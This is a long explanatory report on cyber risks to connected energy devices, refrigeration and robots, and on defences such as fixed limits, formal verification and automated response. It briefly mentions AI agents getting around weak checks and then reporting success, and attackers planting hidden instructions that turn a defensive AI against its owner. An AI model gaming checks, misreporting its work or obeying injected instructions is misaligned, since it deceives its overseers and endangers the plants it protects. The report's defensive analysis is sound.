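A utility can disconnect its own substation from the internet, but it can't do the same to its customers' solar panels. Households and businesses own millions of small machines that affect the electricity or food supply, including home batteries, car chargers, heat pumps, commercial refrigerators and solar inverters, which turn a panel's output into the alternating current the grid uses. Isolating these machines would often defeat their purpose. For example, a car charger that waits for cheap electricity needs a connection to receive the price.

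The maker usually manages these devices through a cloud service. Each device opens a connection to the maker's servers and keeps it open, and the servers send settings, commands and software updates through it. The owner's firewall allows this traffic because the device started the connection from inside the home. Internet scans don't find these devices, but anyone who controls the servers can command all of them at once.

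Stockton sees a security advantage in spreading generation over many small sites, because an attacker has to disrupt far more targets to cause a blackout. But Stockton warns that a flaw shared by many of these systems could let an attacker stop them in several US regions at once. A manufacturer's cloud service creates that kind of shared weakness even if the devices themselves have no flaws.

### How many devices would it take?

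The sudden loss that continental Europe's reserves can cover, 3 gigawatts, is roughly the output of two very large nuclear reactors. A typical home inverter can deliver about 5 kilowatts, so an attacker could cause the same loss by switching off

3,000,000 kW ÷ 5 kW = 600,000 inverters.

This assumes they are all running at full output, which happens only around midday in clear weather. At 60 percent output the attacker would need a million of them, and at night the attack would do nothing, though other devices work at other times.

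| Device and command | Change per device | Devices needed for 3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Solar inverter at full output, switched off | 5 kW | 600,000 |
| Home battery, switched from discharging to charging | 10 kW | 300,000 |
| Car charger, switched on | 7 kW | About 430,000 |
| Heat pump, switched on | 3 kW | 1,000,000 |

The battery counts double because the grid loses 5 kilowatts of supply and gains 5 kilowatts of demand.

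In a 2025 study for the trade association SolarPower Europe, the consultancy DNV found that more than a dozen manufacturers each controlled well over 3 gigawatts of solar capacity. Three gigawatts is less than 1 percent of the European Union's solar capacity, which was about 338 gigawatts at the end of 2024.

Losing 3 gigawatts should not cause a blackout, but it would use up the fast reserves. Until operators replaced them, the grid would have little protection against another loss.

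Researchers have found ways to take over such fleets. In March 2025 the security company Forescout reported 46 new flaws in products from three large inverter makers, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some would have let an attacker take over customers' cloud accounts and then their inverters. The makers fixed them. CISA (2026) issued advisories about three car-charging services on a single day in February.

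A manufacturer can also disrupt equipment without hackers being involved. In November 2024, owners in the United States and several other countries found that their Deye inverters had stopped working and were displaying a message telling them to contact the supplier. The cause was apparently a dispute over who could sell the inverters where.

### Could hijacked appliances black out a grid?

In *BlackIoT* (2018), Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and H. Vincent Poor of Princeton University simulated an attacker controlling a botnet of hijacked appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters. In their model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, a 1 percent rise in demand overloaded some power lines. As those lines failed, their power shifted to other lines, which also failed, until 86 percent of demand was unmet. The attacker would have needed about 210,000 air conditioners to cause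 that rise.

A year later, Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They simulated similar attacks on a large North American grid and modelled its protective equipment in more detail, including the relays that cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. The attacks could still split the grid and leave some people without power, but the protective equipment prevented a general blackout in a wide range of cases.

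The attacker in such simulations usually knows little about the state of the grid. *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) drops that assumption. Its attacker chooses the time and place where a sudden change in demand would do the most harm, and is more likely to succeed than one that switches appliances on at random. Existing protection therefore depends partly on attackers knowing little about the grid, and it will weaken if AI makes it easier to find out where a grid is fragile.

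Estimates for large batteries are less reliable. The security company Centrii calculated that an attacker could destabilise the Texas grid by hijacking 5.4 percent of its batteries, or the British grid by hijacking 29 percent, according to Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026). Even if Texas had 20 gigawatts of batteries, 5.4 percent would be about 1.1 gigawatts, and switching them from full discharge to full charge would shift the balance by 2.2 gigawatts. Texas plans for a sudden loss of about 2.8 gigawatts, so the attacker would have to strike when the grid was already under strain, or reverse the batteries repeatedly so that the swings grew. Centrii also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it assesses such risks for battery owners.

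### The attack on French refrigerators

Hackers have already caused physical damage through hundreds of small devices at once, though they spoiled food rather than cutting off electricity. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites in France, mostly supermarkets, of which the country has about 10,000. They ordered the equipment into long defrost cycles, which use heat to melt ice. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). The heat also started at least 15 fires, according to Martin's *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (2026).

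At a supermarket in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, the attack probably began around 11 p.m. Nobody noticed until 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the storage area flooded by a sprinkler that the heat had set off. The hackers had reportedly extended the defrost cycle from one hour to eight, which delayed the alarms, according to Antena 3's *Cum au fost atacate sute de frigidere din magazinele din Franța* (2026). Refrigeration controllers commonly ignore high temperatures during a defrost, since some warming is normal.

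Losses varied widely. One manager in Normandy threw away €3,000 worth of food and had his equipment running again the same day, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. Two shops in Alsace lost a combined €270,000. Estimates put the national total in the tens of millions of euros.

The hackers took advantage of controllers that were directly exposed to the internet and had weak passwords, according to Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*. Early reports had blamed known flaws in controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss, but Vincent Strubel, head of the French cyber security agency ANSSI, told the Senate that the hackers had not used those flaws. ANSSI has advised against exposing controllers directly to the internet since 2014 but can't compel supermarkets to follow this advice,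 as Laurence's *Cyberattaque des frigos* explains. Many of the controllers were also too old to receive updates. Danfoss had stopped supporting one model in 2016 and another in 2021, according to UA.News' *Хакеры атаковали холодильные системы в восьми странах Европы*. There is no confirmed evidence that the hackers used AI.

On 9 November, France blamed the supermarket refrigerator hacks on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard called Shahid Kaveh, which US agencies consider another name for CyberAv3ngers. French investigators cited traces of Farsi, as well as infrastructure and methods that matched the unit's earlier attacks. They also found that the unit had attacked several small hydroelectric plants at the same time, causing moderate disruption. Iran denies involvement, and Reuters could not establish exactly how the French reached their conclusion, according to The Straits Times' *France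 accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.

Hackers struck again on the night of 1 November, this time in at least 11 countries. The French findings don't cover this second wave. At three French blood banks, the hackers got in through a refrigeration supplier and set the cold rooms' temperature and defrost thresholds very high. Help Net Security's *Cyberattack hits French blood banks* (2026) reports that the blood service's alarms detected the change in time. Staff moved the blood and lost none of it.

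Owners quickly fixed the most basic weakness, direct exposure to the internet. Poireault (2026), in *France*, reports that the number of exposed Danfoss controllers in France fell by 71 percent within days. In Britain, after researchers found a serious flaw in a different make of controller in late October, retailers and officials took thousands of controllers off the open internet (Cybernews, *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers*). Since so many owners could disconnect within days, direct exposure had probably been more a convenience than a necessity. But disconnecting doesn't help a customer whose supplier has been hacked, as the blood banks discovered.

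A more capable attacker wouldn't need weak passwords. Researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue took an hour, without AI, to find six flaws in what was then the latest software for one Danfoss controller. Any of them might let an attacker take over the device without logging in. The controller also lacks secure boot, which checks that a device runs only its maker's software, so malicious code could survive a reset or an update, according to Mynavi News' *冷蔵・冷凍設備の制御装置に6件の脆弱性、認証なしで乗っ取りの恐れ* (2026).

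In August, researchers at the security company Claroty showed that a hijacked controller could stop the cooling while reporting normal temperatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. That could be worse than the October attack, when staff threw away the food because they could see that it had spoiled. If an attacker warmed the food for a few hours and then cooled it again, staff might sell it. A cheap thermometer with its own alarm and no link to the controller would detect the warming.

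### Robots and automated facilities

In February 2026 a man who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a games controller accidentally gained control of thousands of other people's robots. He had used an AI coding tool to make the connection, according to *Des cybercriminels ont dégelé les congélateurs de centaines de supermarchés* (2026). The robots were sound enough, but the maker's service evidently didn't check properly who owned each one.

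Staff can usually stop the large machines in factories and warehouses on site. An emergency stop on an industrial robot cuts the power to its motors through dedicated wiring, so it works whatever the software commands. But somebody has to notice that something is wrong first, and a hijacker may keep the machine working, which would make the hijacking harder to notice.

| Machine | Can staff stop it on site? | What a hijacker could do while it runs |
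|---|---|---|
| Robot arm in a factory | Yes, with a hard-wired stop | Make subtly defective products |
| Warehouse robots | Yes, but they need the fleet software to resume work | Cause collisions or misplace stock |
| Hospital delivery robot | Yes, if someone is beside it | Block corridors or spy through its cameras |
| Laboratory instrument | Yes | Falsify results |
| Walking robot | Yes, but it may fall over | Hit people or attack nearby robots |

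Researchers have demonstrated several of these possibilities. In 2017 a team from the Polytechnic University of Milan and the security company Trend Micro changed the settings of an ABB robot arm so that it strayed slightly from its path, an error that a person might not see but that could ruin a precision part. The team also showed that a hijacker could mislead the operator about whether the arm was in a safe mode. In 2022 the security company Cynerio found five flaws in a hospital delivery robot that could have let an attacker steer it and use its cameras. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that an attacker could alter the results of some Illumina gene sequencers. The makers issued fixes, and neither warning involved a known attack on patients.

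Some robots can also spread an attack without the internet. In 2025, researchers published a flaw that let them use Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to take over several models of walking robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. A hijacked robot could then take over others within range. A factory that cut its internet connection would still have to switch off or secure the robots' radios.

The most destructive attacks have involved heavy industrial equipment. In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow attacked an Iranian steelworks and published a video of molten steel pouring onto the floor and starting a fire. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) describes an attack on an Israeli food processing plant that caused a refrigeration unit to fail.

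The damage a hijacker can do with a fleet depends on how much each machine decides for itself. A warehouse robot may take its route from a central service but use its own sensors to stop before it hits someone. If a separate safety controller handles that stop and caps the robot's speed, someone who hijacks the service can cause confusion but few injuries. If the warehouse also runs the fleet software on a local server, an attack on the robots' maker reaches one fewer site. However, the warehouse then has to maintain the server, and the maker can't tune the whole fleet using data from every customer.

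### Limits fixed in the device

The simplest protection for a refrigerator is a limit that its controller can't override. US agencies advise operators to set temperature limits in the devices downstream of the controller, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). A mechanical timer that cut off the defrost heater after an hour would have blocked the eight-hour cycles in France, and a thermal switch on the heater could have prevented fires. Like the engineered controls in large plants, these devices reduce flexibility. Some freezers need longer defrosts in humid weather, and a technician would have to visit to change the limit.

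An inflexible limit can become dangerous when many devices share it. Older German rules required small solar systems to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, slightly above the normal 50. This was harmless while solar power was rare, but later it meant that several gigawatts could disconnect at once. From 2012, Germany had to adjust about 315,000 systems, often by sending a technician. In Hawaii, the manufacturer Enphase changed the settings of some 800,000 small inverters remotely in a single day in 2015.

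The same remote access that was convenient in Hawaii also creates the danger. Designers can reduce the conflict between the two by fixing only the limits that protect the device, such as a heater's maximum temperature, and leaving grid settings adjustable within a safe range.

### Slowing down mass commands

Britain requires new home and workplace car chargers to wait a random time, normally up to 10 minutes, before they respond to a scheduled change or a remote command. The rule is there mainly to stop thousands of cars from starting to charge at the same moment when a cheap tariff begins, but it also blunts attacks. If a hijacker switches on 430,000 chargers, demand rises by

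3,000 MW ÷ 10 minutes = 300 MW per minute,

or about 150 megawatts in the first half minute. The fastest reserves can easily cover that, and operators have time to bring in slower ones. They still have to find the full 3 gigawatts within 10 minutes.

Drivers lose a few minutes of charging and can override the delay. The grid loses more, because it pays the owners of some batteries and chargers for a response within seconds when a power station fails. The British rule exempts these services, which may give an attacker a way around it. A better design might let each device respond immediately to the frequency it measures at its own socket and delay only the commands that arrive over the internet. The delay also has to be built in where a remote update can't remove it.

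Updates need their own delay, because a malicious one can replace the software that enforces all the other limits. A signature does not protect against an attacker inside the manufacturer's systems, as the SolarWinds attack showed, and such an attacker could also send the update to every device at once instead of in stages. It is safer for each device to set its own delay. If 600,000 inverters each wait a random period of up to 14 days, about 43,000 of them, or 0.2 gigawatts, install the update each day, so a visible fault would appear long before the attacker controlled all 3 gigawatts.

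The delay would not stop dormant code, and it would also hold back genuine repairs, leaving known flaws open for up to two weeks. The maker could shorten the wait for an urgent repair if an independent body also signed it.

### Working without the cloud

An attacker can easily switch off a device that needs its maker's servers to function. Inverters usually don't need them. CERT Polska (2026) found that the Polish wind and solar farms kept generating after intruders cut their links to the grid operator. A refrigerator can likewise keep its last safe temperature, and a charger can follow a schedule stored in its own memory.

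Some owners could go further and let the cloud service receive data but not send commands. They would lose remote repairs, control by phone, and any payments from aggregators for adjusting their power use. A small grocer might have to pay for a technician's visit each time a freezer needed adjusting. Makers would lose subscription revenue, so they have little reason to offer this unless customers or regulators demand it.

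Lithuania has chosen a narrower restriction. Since May 2025 it has barred companies from China and other countries it considers hostile from remotely controlling new solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kilowatts. An owner can still buy Chinese equipment but needs someone else to manage it remotely. The law does not cover most rooftop solar systems. It also protects better against a manufacturer that intends harm than against security mistakes, because an attacker can hijack a trusted provider too.

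### Smaller providers or larger reserves

Regulators could also limit how much capacity one provider controls. Suppose a single company manages 20 gigawatts of inverters, more than the grid can afford to lose at once, and has a 1 percent chance each year of losing control of them. If ten independent companies manage 2 gigawatts each, with the same chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 9.6 percent, but the grid's reserves can cover the loss of 2 gigawatts. The chance that two or more fail in the same year is only about 0.4 percent, and they would have to fail at nearly the same time to overwhelm the reserves.

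The calculation assumes that the ten companies are independent, but they may rent servers from the same cloud provider or buy the same communications chip. An attacker that can run hundreds of copies of itself may also attack all ten at once, and small companies can afford fewer security staff. Splitting control protects well against accidents and ordinary hackers, but much less well against a far more capable adversary. It also loses economies of scale and makes it harder to coordinate the devices to support the grid.

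Grid operators could instead keep enough reserves to survive the loss of the largest provider. If that provider controlled 10 gigawatts, continental Europe would need 7 gigawatts more than it has now. At an illustrative price of €10 per megawatt per hour, the extra reserves would cost

7,000 MW × 8,760 hours × €10 ≈ €613 million a year,

or about €1.50 for each of the 400 million people the grid serves. That is cheap compared with a continental blackout, although buying so much more reserve could push the price up. The money would also be wasted if the reserves came from batteries that depended on the hijacked service. An operator would have to buy at least some of them from power stations and batteries that no outside provider can command.

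## Can verified software and automated defence make connection safe enough?

Many inverters, chargers and freezers will stay online even if their owners learn about the risks, and some plants earn too much from their connections to give them up. Manufacturers and operators could instead remove the flaws that let attackers in and use automated defences that respond as fast as an attack develops. If this worked well enough, a utility could stay connected and keep its market savings and remote repairs.

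### What a proof establishes

Programmers mostly look for flaws by testing, which covers only the cases they try. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification in every case. Suppose a controller receives an order for *x* kilograms of chlorine an hour, and the specification says that its output *y* must never exceed 2.5. The program sets

*y* = *x* if *x* ≤ 2.5, and *y* = 2.5 otherwise.

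When *x* is 2.5 or less, *y* equals *x* and is within the limit. When *x* is more than 2.5, *y* is exactly 2.5. These are the only cases, so the program meets its specification for every possible order. If the order is a 32-bit number, a tester would have to try about 4.3 billion values to be equally sure. A second input of the same size would raise that to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

Proofs about real programs are far longer, so a computer checks them. The checking is mechanical, though finding a proof can take great ingenuity. A correct proof also passes the test for safeguards proposed earlier, because it doesn't depend on outwitting anyone. Even a far more capable attacker can't find a kind of flaw that the program doesn't have.

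### A kernel and a helicopter

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, and it controls which programs can use which devices and parts of memory. In 2009, seL4's developers completed their first proof, which showed that its roughly 10,000 lines of code always behave as specified. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, later proofs showed that a program running on a suitably configured seL4 system can't read or change another program's data without permission.

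The work was slow, taking about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the proofs have since grown to around 200,000 lines.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested the approach on vehicles in a programme called HACMS. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that, at the start, professional hackers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over a small quadcopter in flight, and gained enough control of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

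Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it was free of a large class of memory errors that hackers often exploit, and that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The hackers got another six weeks and the new source code, but failed to break in.

According to DARPA, the team let the hackers attack the Little Bird in February 2017 during a flight with two test pilots on board. The hackers used malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick that someone had inserted during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the safety of the flight, because seL4 isolated those subsystems from the ones needed to fly safely.

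Most of the helicopter's software was unverified, and Boeing's engineers did most of the redesign. That is encouraging for makers of industrial equipment, who could protect an existing product without proving every line correct. The hackers' failure is weaker evidence that the design would stop a far more capable attacker, which might find in an hour what they missed in six weeks. Against such an attacker, the proofs are better evidence of security than the test, but only for what they cover.

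### What a proof leaves out

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used data compression program, in the language Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. A researcher then set another AI agent to attack the program without telling it the code had been verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that the agent ran more than 105 million tests over a weekend and found no memory errors in the verified code. But it did find one in the software that runs every Lean program. It also crashed the program through a part that opens archive files, which the first agents had never verified.

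The gaps would be similar in a plant.

| What the proof may miss | An example in a plant |
|---|---|
| A mistake in the specification | The controller never doses more than 2.5 kilograms of chlorine an hour, but an attacker cuts the flow of water |
| Faulty hardware | A damaged memory chip changes a stored limit |
| Unverified software | The attacker gets in through a network driver |
| An impostor with valid credentials | An attacker with a stolen password opens a breaker |
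| Information that leaks through timing | The attacker works out a secret key from how long the device takes to respond |

Fisher and colleagues assumed the hardware was correct and attackers had no physical access. They also acknowledged that someone with the right credentials could still send the quadcopter commands. This last limitation matters most for infrastructure. In Ukraine in 2015, the intruders used stolen logins to open breakers, which would have worked even if the software had been flawless. The attackers who hit American water utilities in July 2026 didn't need a conventional software flaw either, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*.

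Verified parts can also form an unsafe whole. Anjana Rajan, a former White House official, warns in the seL4 (2026) summit programme that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". A grid of fully verified relays could still collapse if each one disconnected its own plant to protect it, as happened in Spain with ordinary relays.

### Could every order carry a proof?

Designers could close part of the impostor gap by building equipment to carry out an order only if it comes with a proof of safety, whoever sent it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose a similar approach for powerful AI in general. People would describe physical and digital systems in formal terms and define "guardrails" that limit what may happen to them. An AI system would then have to prove that each action it recommended stayed within those limits, so nobody would need to understand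 how it had reached the recommendation.

On a power grid, an AI dispatcher might send a substation an order to open a breaker, along with a proof that no remaining line would then carry more than its limit. A small device at the substation would check the proof and reject the order if any step failed. The device could be far less capable than the dispatcher, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A hijacker could still send orders, but the device would accept only those proven to meet the same limits.

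Tegmark and Omohundro say that only their approach guarantees safe control of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual task. Sceptics had already doubted such guarantees. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks that proving a real system safe would probably take more computing power than anyone could supply. He adds that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. The paper also quotes the objection that no hard guarantee is possible for a fallible system that adapts to an unpredictable world.

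These objections are strong against a promise that a general AI will never harm anyone, since nobody can write down everything that "harm" covers. They are much weaker against a claim about the current in six power lines, because engineers have good equations for current that physicists are unlikely to revise.

The substation's device would still depend on accurate readings from the lines. An attacker that falsified those readings could attach a valid proof to a dangerous order. The device would therefore need its own sensors, and the operator would still want a relay in case the model was wrong.

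### What cheaper proofs change

The old objection to verification was that it took too much labour. At seL4's rate of about 500 lines per person-year, a control product with 500,000 lines of code would take 1,000 person-years to verify.

AI has since produced much larger proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and wrote out its results in full in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026)). Cook (2026) estimated in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed 132,800 hours to write the proof in Lean, or about 66 years of full-time work for one person. A reader replied, without giving a source, that OpenAI had used only $1 million to $2 million of computing.

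Software shows similar savings. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook on program verification from one proof language to another, and proved the translation correct. This took about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand, a 350-fold saving. Industrial code is almost certainly harder, because a textbook is tidy and a translation comes with a clear definition of success. A 350-fold saving would cut the 1,000 person-years to about three. A 30-fold saving would still leave 33, which a large manufacturer could afford for a product it sells for decades.

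Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, expects the change to go further. He argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that once AI can write verified software as easily as unverified software, verification will speed up development instead of slowing it down, because companies can skip months of testing. The flaws in the zlib program suggest that they should keep some of that testing.

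Someone also has to decide what to prove. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could prove most individual functions that came with a good specification, but it found no evidence that models could turn the goal of a whole project into the right specification for each part. Newer models are probably better at this, but an AI can't tell from the code alone that a town's chlorine limit should depend on the flow of water. An agent may also try to get around a weak check and then report success, so people have to examine the specification closely even if they never read the proof. When proofs take little effort, engineers can correct a specification and have the AI prove the program again.

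### Verifying control software

Work on industrial code is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, *ESBMC-PLC+* introduced a free tool that verifies PLC programs in all three main formats. Two are forms of the ladder diagram, a notation that imitates the wiring of old relay circuits and is used in over 60 percent of installed systems in North American and Japanese manufacturing.

A PLC repeats its scan indefinitely, so no tool can simulate every scan. The new tool instead uses a form of mathematical induction. Suppose two pumps must never run together, and both are off when the controller starts. If no single scan can take the controller from a state with at most one pump running to a state with both running, they will never run together. When checking one scan isn't enough to prove this, the tool checks several in a row.

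*ESBMC-PLC+* acknowledges that the gap between research and engineering practice "remains wide". Verification also offers limited security, because the proof applies only to the program that the engineers checked. If an attacker loads a different program, as the intruders at the Saudi plant did, the proof no longer applies. The controller therefore needs a key switch that blocks program changes, or verified software that controls which programs it will accept.

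ABB, which makes protection and control equipment for power grids, is evaluating seL4 as a way to run critical functions and less critical services on the same hardware. Philipp Scholl of ABB told the seL4 summit that the company could then update the less critical services without disturbing the certified functions. This would remove one reason for delaying patches, but ABB has described an evaluation, not a product. Jorgensen, Chang and colleagues at Purdue University are using language models to reduce the manual work of verifying C and C++ code, which much machinery depends on (*LAFVT*, 2026).

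Verification is probably most useful for a small device like the one suggested earlier, which would sit between a plant and the outside world and accept only a few messages. Its program would be short enough to specify well, and a proof would show that no malformed message could take over the device.

### Project Glasswing

Most existing software will never be proven correct, so its makers have to find and fix its flaws. AI has made finding them much faster. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. In the first weeks, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company later invited about 150 more organisations, including some in power and water, according to its *Expanding Project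 Glasswing*.

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone can copy and many industrial products contain. Anthropic (2026) published the following counts, which run to 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
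| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The gap between possible flaws and patches was still widening. Between about the start of September and 2 November, possible flaws rose by almost 12,000 and patches by 208.

Critics doubt some of the figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 patches when its detailed list showed 202. After the May report, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had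 been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. These criticisms leave the number of dangerous flaws uncertain but support the conclusion that repair is the slow step.

Companies that own their code can move faster than volunteers. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as in an earlier version checked with an older model. A controller manufacturer could do the same before a product goes on sale, when fixing a flaw doesn't require stopping a plant.

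Some of the flaws in older code already affect infrastructure software. The dashboard lists a serious one in open62541, a library that lets industrial machines exchange data. Another, in the encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker forge digital certificates. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, and a patch protects only the devices that install it.

### Patches that arrive late or never

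Equipment in substations and power stations can wait months or years for a patch because installing one often requires a planned outage, help from the vendor and a regulator's approval, according to the trade magazine POWER. Restarting a controller in the middle of a process can interrupt the service, a security executive says in SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns*. Holm Security's *Three years and counting* (2026) reports that the typical critical flaw still open in an industrial system became public more than three years ago and has a fix or workaround. Holm sells tools for managing such flaws and doesn't give its sample size, but its finding fits the way plants operate.

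Other flaws have no fix. TechRadar reports that the security firm Securin studied 236 suppliers of equipment to water facilities and found that 42 percent of the flaws it identified had no patch from the manufacturer. Some makers have closed or stopped supporting the product. Operators can then only replace the device or put a protective system in front of it.

Faster discovery makes slow patching more dangerous. If researchers publish ten serious flaws a year in a plant's equipment and each stays open for three years, the plant has

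10 × 3 = 30

open flaws at any time. If AI raises the rate to 100 a year and the plant patches no faster, the number climbs to 300. To get back to 30, the plant would have to install each patch within about three and a half months. The rate should eventually fall as the old flaws run out, but a plant could spend years in the worst part of the transition.

A patch can help an attacker, because comparing the old software with the new shows where the flaw was. Lantronix fixed a flaw in a device that connects older equipment to networks. Hackers then exploited the flaw two weeks before the researchers who had found it published their report. The researchers suspect that the hackers worked backwards from the patch, according to ITPro's *Hackers are exploiting flaws faster than companies can disclose them*. AI is good at this kind of analysis. A plant that has to wait for its next outage to install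 a fix may therefore be in more danger the day after the fix is released than the day before.

### Responding at machine speed

An automated defence could protect a plant while it waits for a patch. The fastest AI-assisted attacks now go from entry to stealing data in 25 minutes, according to a Palo Alto Networks report cited by POWER. Amazon's cloud business says AI has cut the time its engineers need to analyse security logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes. At the large Polish heat plant in 2025, security software stopped the wiper without needing human approval.

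Speed would be especially valuable to a utility that relies on isolation on demand. In the earlier invented example comparing the costs of isolation, raising the chance of disconnecting in time from 20 to 80 percent was worth $120 million a year. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues more broadly that defenders who keep working at human speed will lose to attackers who don't. It acknowledges that the strongest results so far come from pilots and other controlled settings.

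The main difficulty is that attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a system checks a plant once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, and wrongly reports an attack once in 100,000 checks. It will raise about

525,600 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 5.3

false alarms a year. If a real attack comes once in ten years and the system always detects it, about 98 percent of its alarms will be false. A utility with 200 such sites would have nearly three false alarms a day.

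The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. A plant that can run in isolation may lose only some market income and an hour of its staff's time. A pipeline like Colonial's in 2021, which couldn't run without its office systems, would stop delivering fuel. An attacker might also cause false alarms on purpose, and could shut down eight power stations without hijacking them if faking an intrusion is enough to trigger a shutdown.

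One mistake can affect many sites when they all use the same product. In July 2024, with no attacker involved, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

### How much authority should the defender have?

An automated defence that can control equipment is also a target for hijacking. CSIS describes attackers who hide instructions in material that a defensive AI reads, which can make it reveal information or turn its defences against its owner. Other attackers corrupt its training data. A system that monitors a network has to read what an intruder sends, so it is always exposed to such tricks. If it also had permission to open breakers, an intruder who deceived it could open them without attacking any controller.

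In December 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and seven other agencies published joint principles on using AI in operational technology. They wrote that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their reasons include invented answers, decisions that nobody can explain, and models that become less accurate as a plant changes. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may forget how to run the equipment by hand.

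The agencies accept some uses of AI, such as a model that predicts when a generator will need maintenance. They prefer that the plant send data out to the model without giving it permanent access to the plant's systems. Where AI controls equipment, they want people involved in important decisions and able to switch back to conventional automation or manual control.

AI has improved a great deal since then, and the argument that it is unreliable may weaken further. The danger of manipulation is likely to last longer, because attackers will have better models too. Requiring a person to approve every response would give up the speed that makes automated defence attractive, but the agencies warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

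Operators can ease this conflict by separating actions that limit access from actions that move machinery. An automated defence could block a login or cut a vendor's connection at once, since staff can easily reverse a mistake. It would have no authority to change a chlorine dose, open a breaker or bypass a safety system. The plant could enforce this physically by giving the defence a single output, wired to a switch that disconnects the outside link. Only someone on site could turn the link back on. An attacker who took over the defence could then cut the plant off from outside but couldn't use the defence to operate its machinery.

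Isolating hundreds of plants at once could harm a grid that needs them to coordinate. The automated system could therefore cut remote access and office links by itself, but leave a person to decide whether to cut the link to the grid operator. An attacker might still use that link, so it is the best place for a small verified device that accepts only a few safe orders.

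## Who argues for building to this standard now, and who against?

Engineers know how to build flow switches, separate networks and small verified devices, but someone has to decide they are worth the money. Support for making vital systems withstand a far more capable adversary comes from engineers and security agencies who worry mainly about hostile states, and from researchers who worry about AI that escapes human control. These two groups seldom work together. Their opponents range from utility managers who find the worst scenarios far-fetched to AI researchers who take them so seriously that they doubt a well-protected grid would help.

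### Protection that is useful in several futures

The simplest argument for the standard doesn't depend on a forecast about AI. A flow switch on a chlorine pump protects against a superhuman system, but also against a foreign army's hackers, a criminal gang and a technician who types the wrong number. A utility can therefore justify buying one even if the superhuman system never appears. The argument is weaker for measures needed only against such a system. For example, a controller that requires two signatures based on different mathematics adds almost no protection against a criminal who guesses passwords.

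Acting early can also save money. A utility about to buy relays for the next 20 years can specify better ones at little extra cost, but if it has to replace them after five years, it pays twice.

Brian Jackson of RAND reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about accidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he expects damaging incidents to become routine as companies put AI agents into already complicated systems. He thinks strategists have concentrated on the extremes, human extinction or radical abundance, and neglected the many futures in between, where incidents cost anything from millions to billions of dollars. In those futures, a country that came second in the race for the best AI could still end up ahead if it lost less to accidents. His scenarios are hypothetical, so they support spending something on resilience but can't be used to work out how much a utility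 should spend.

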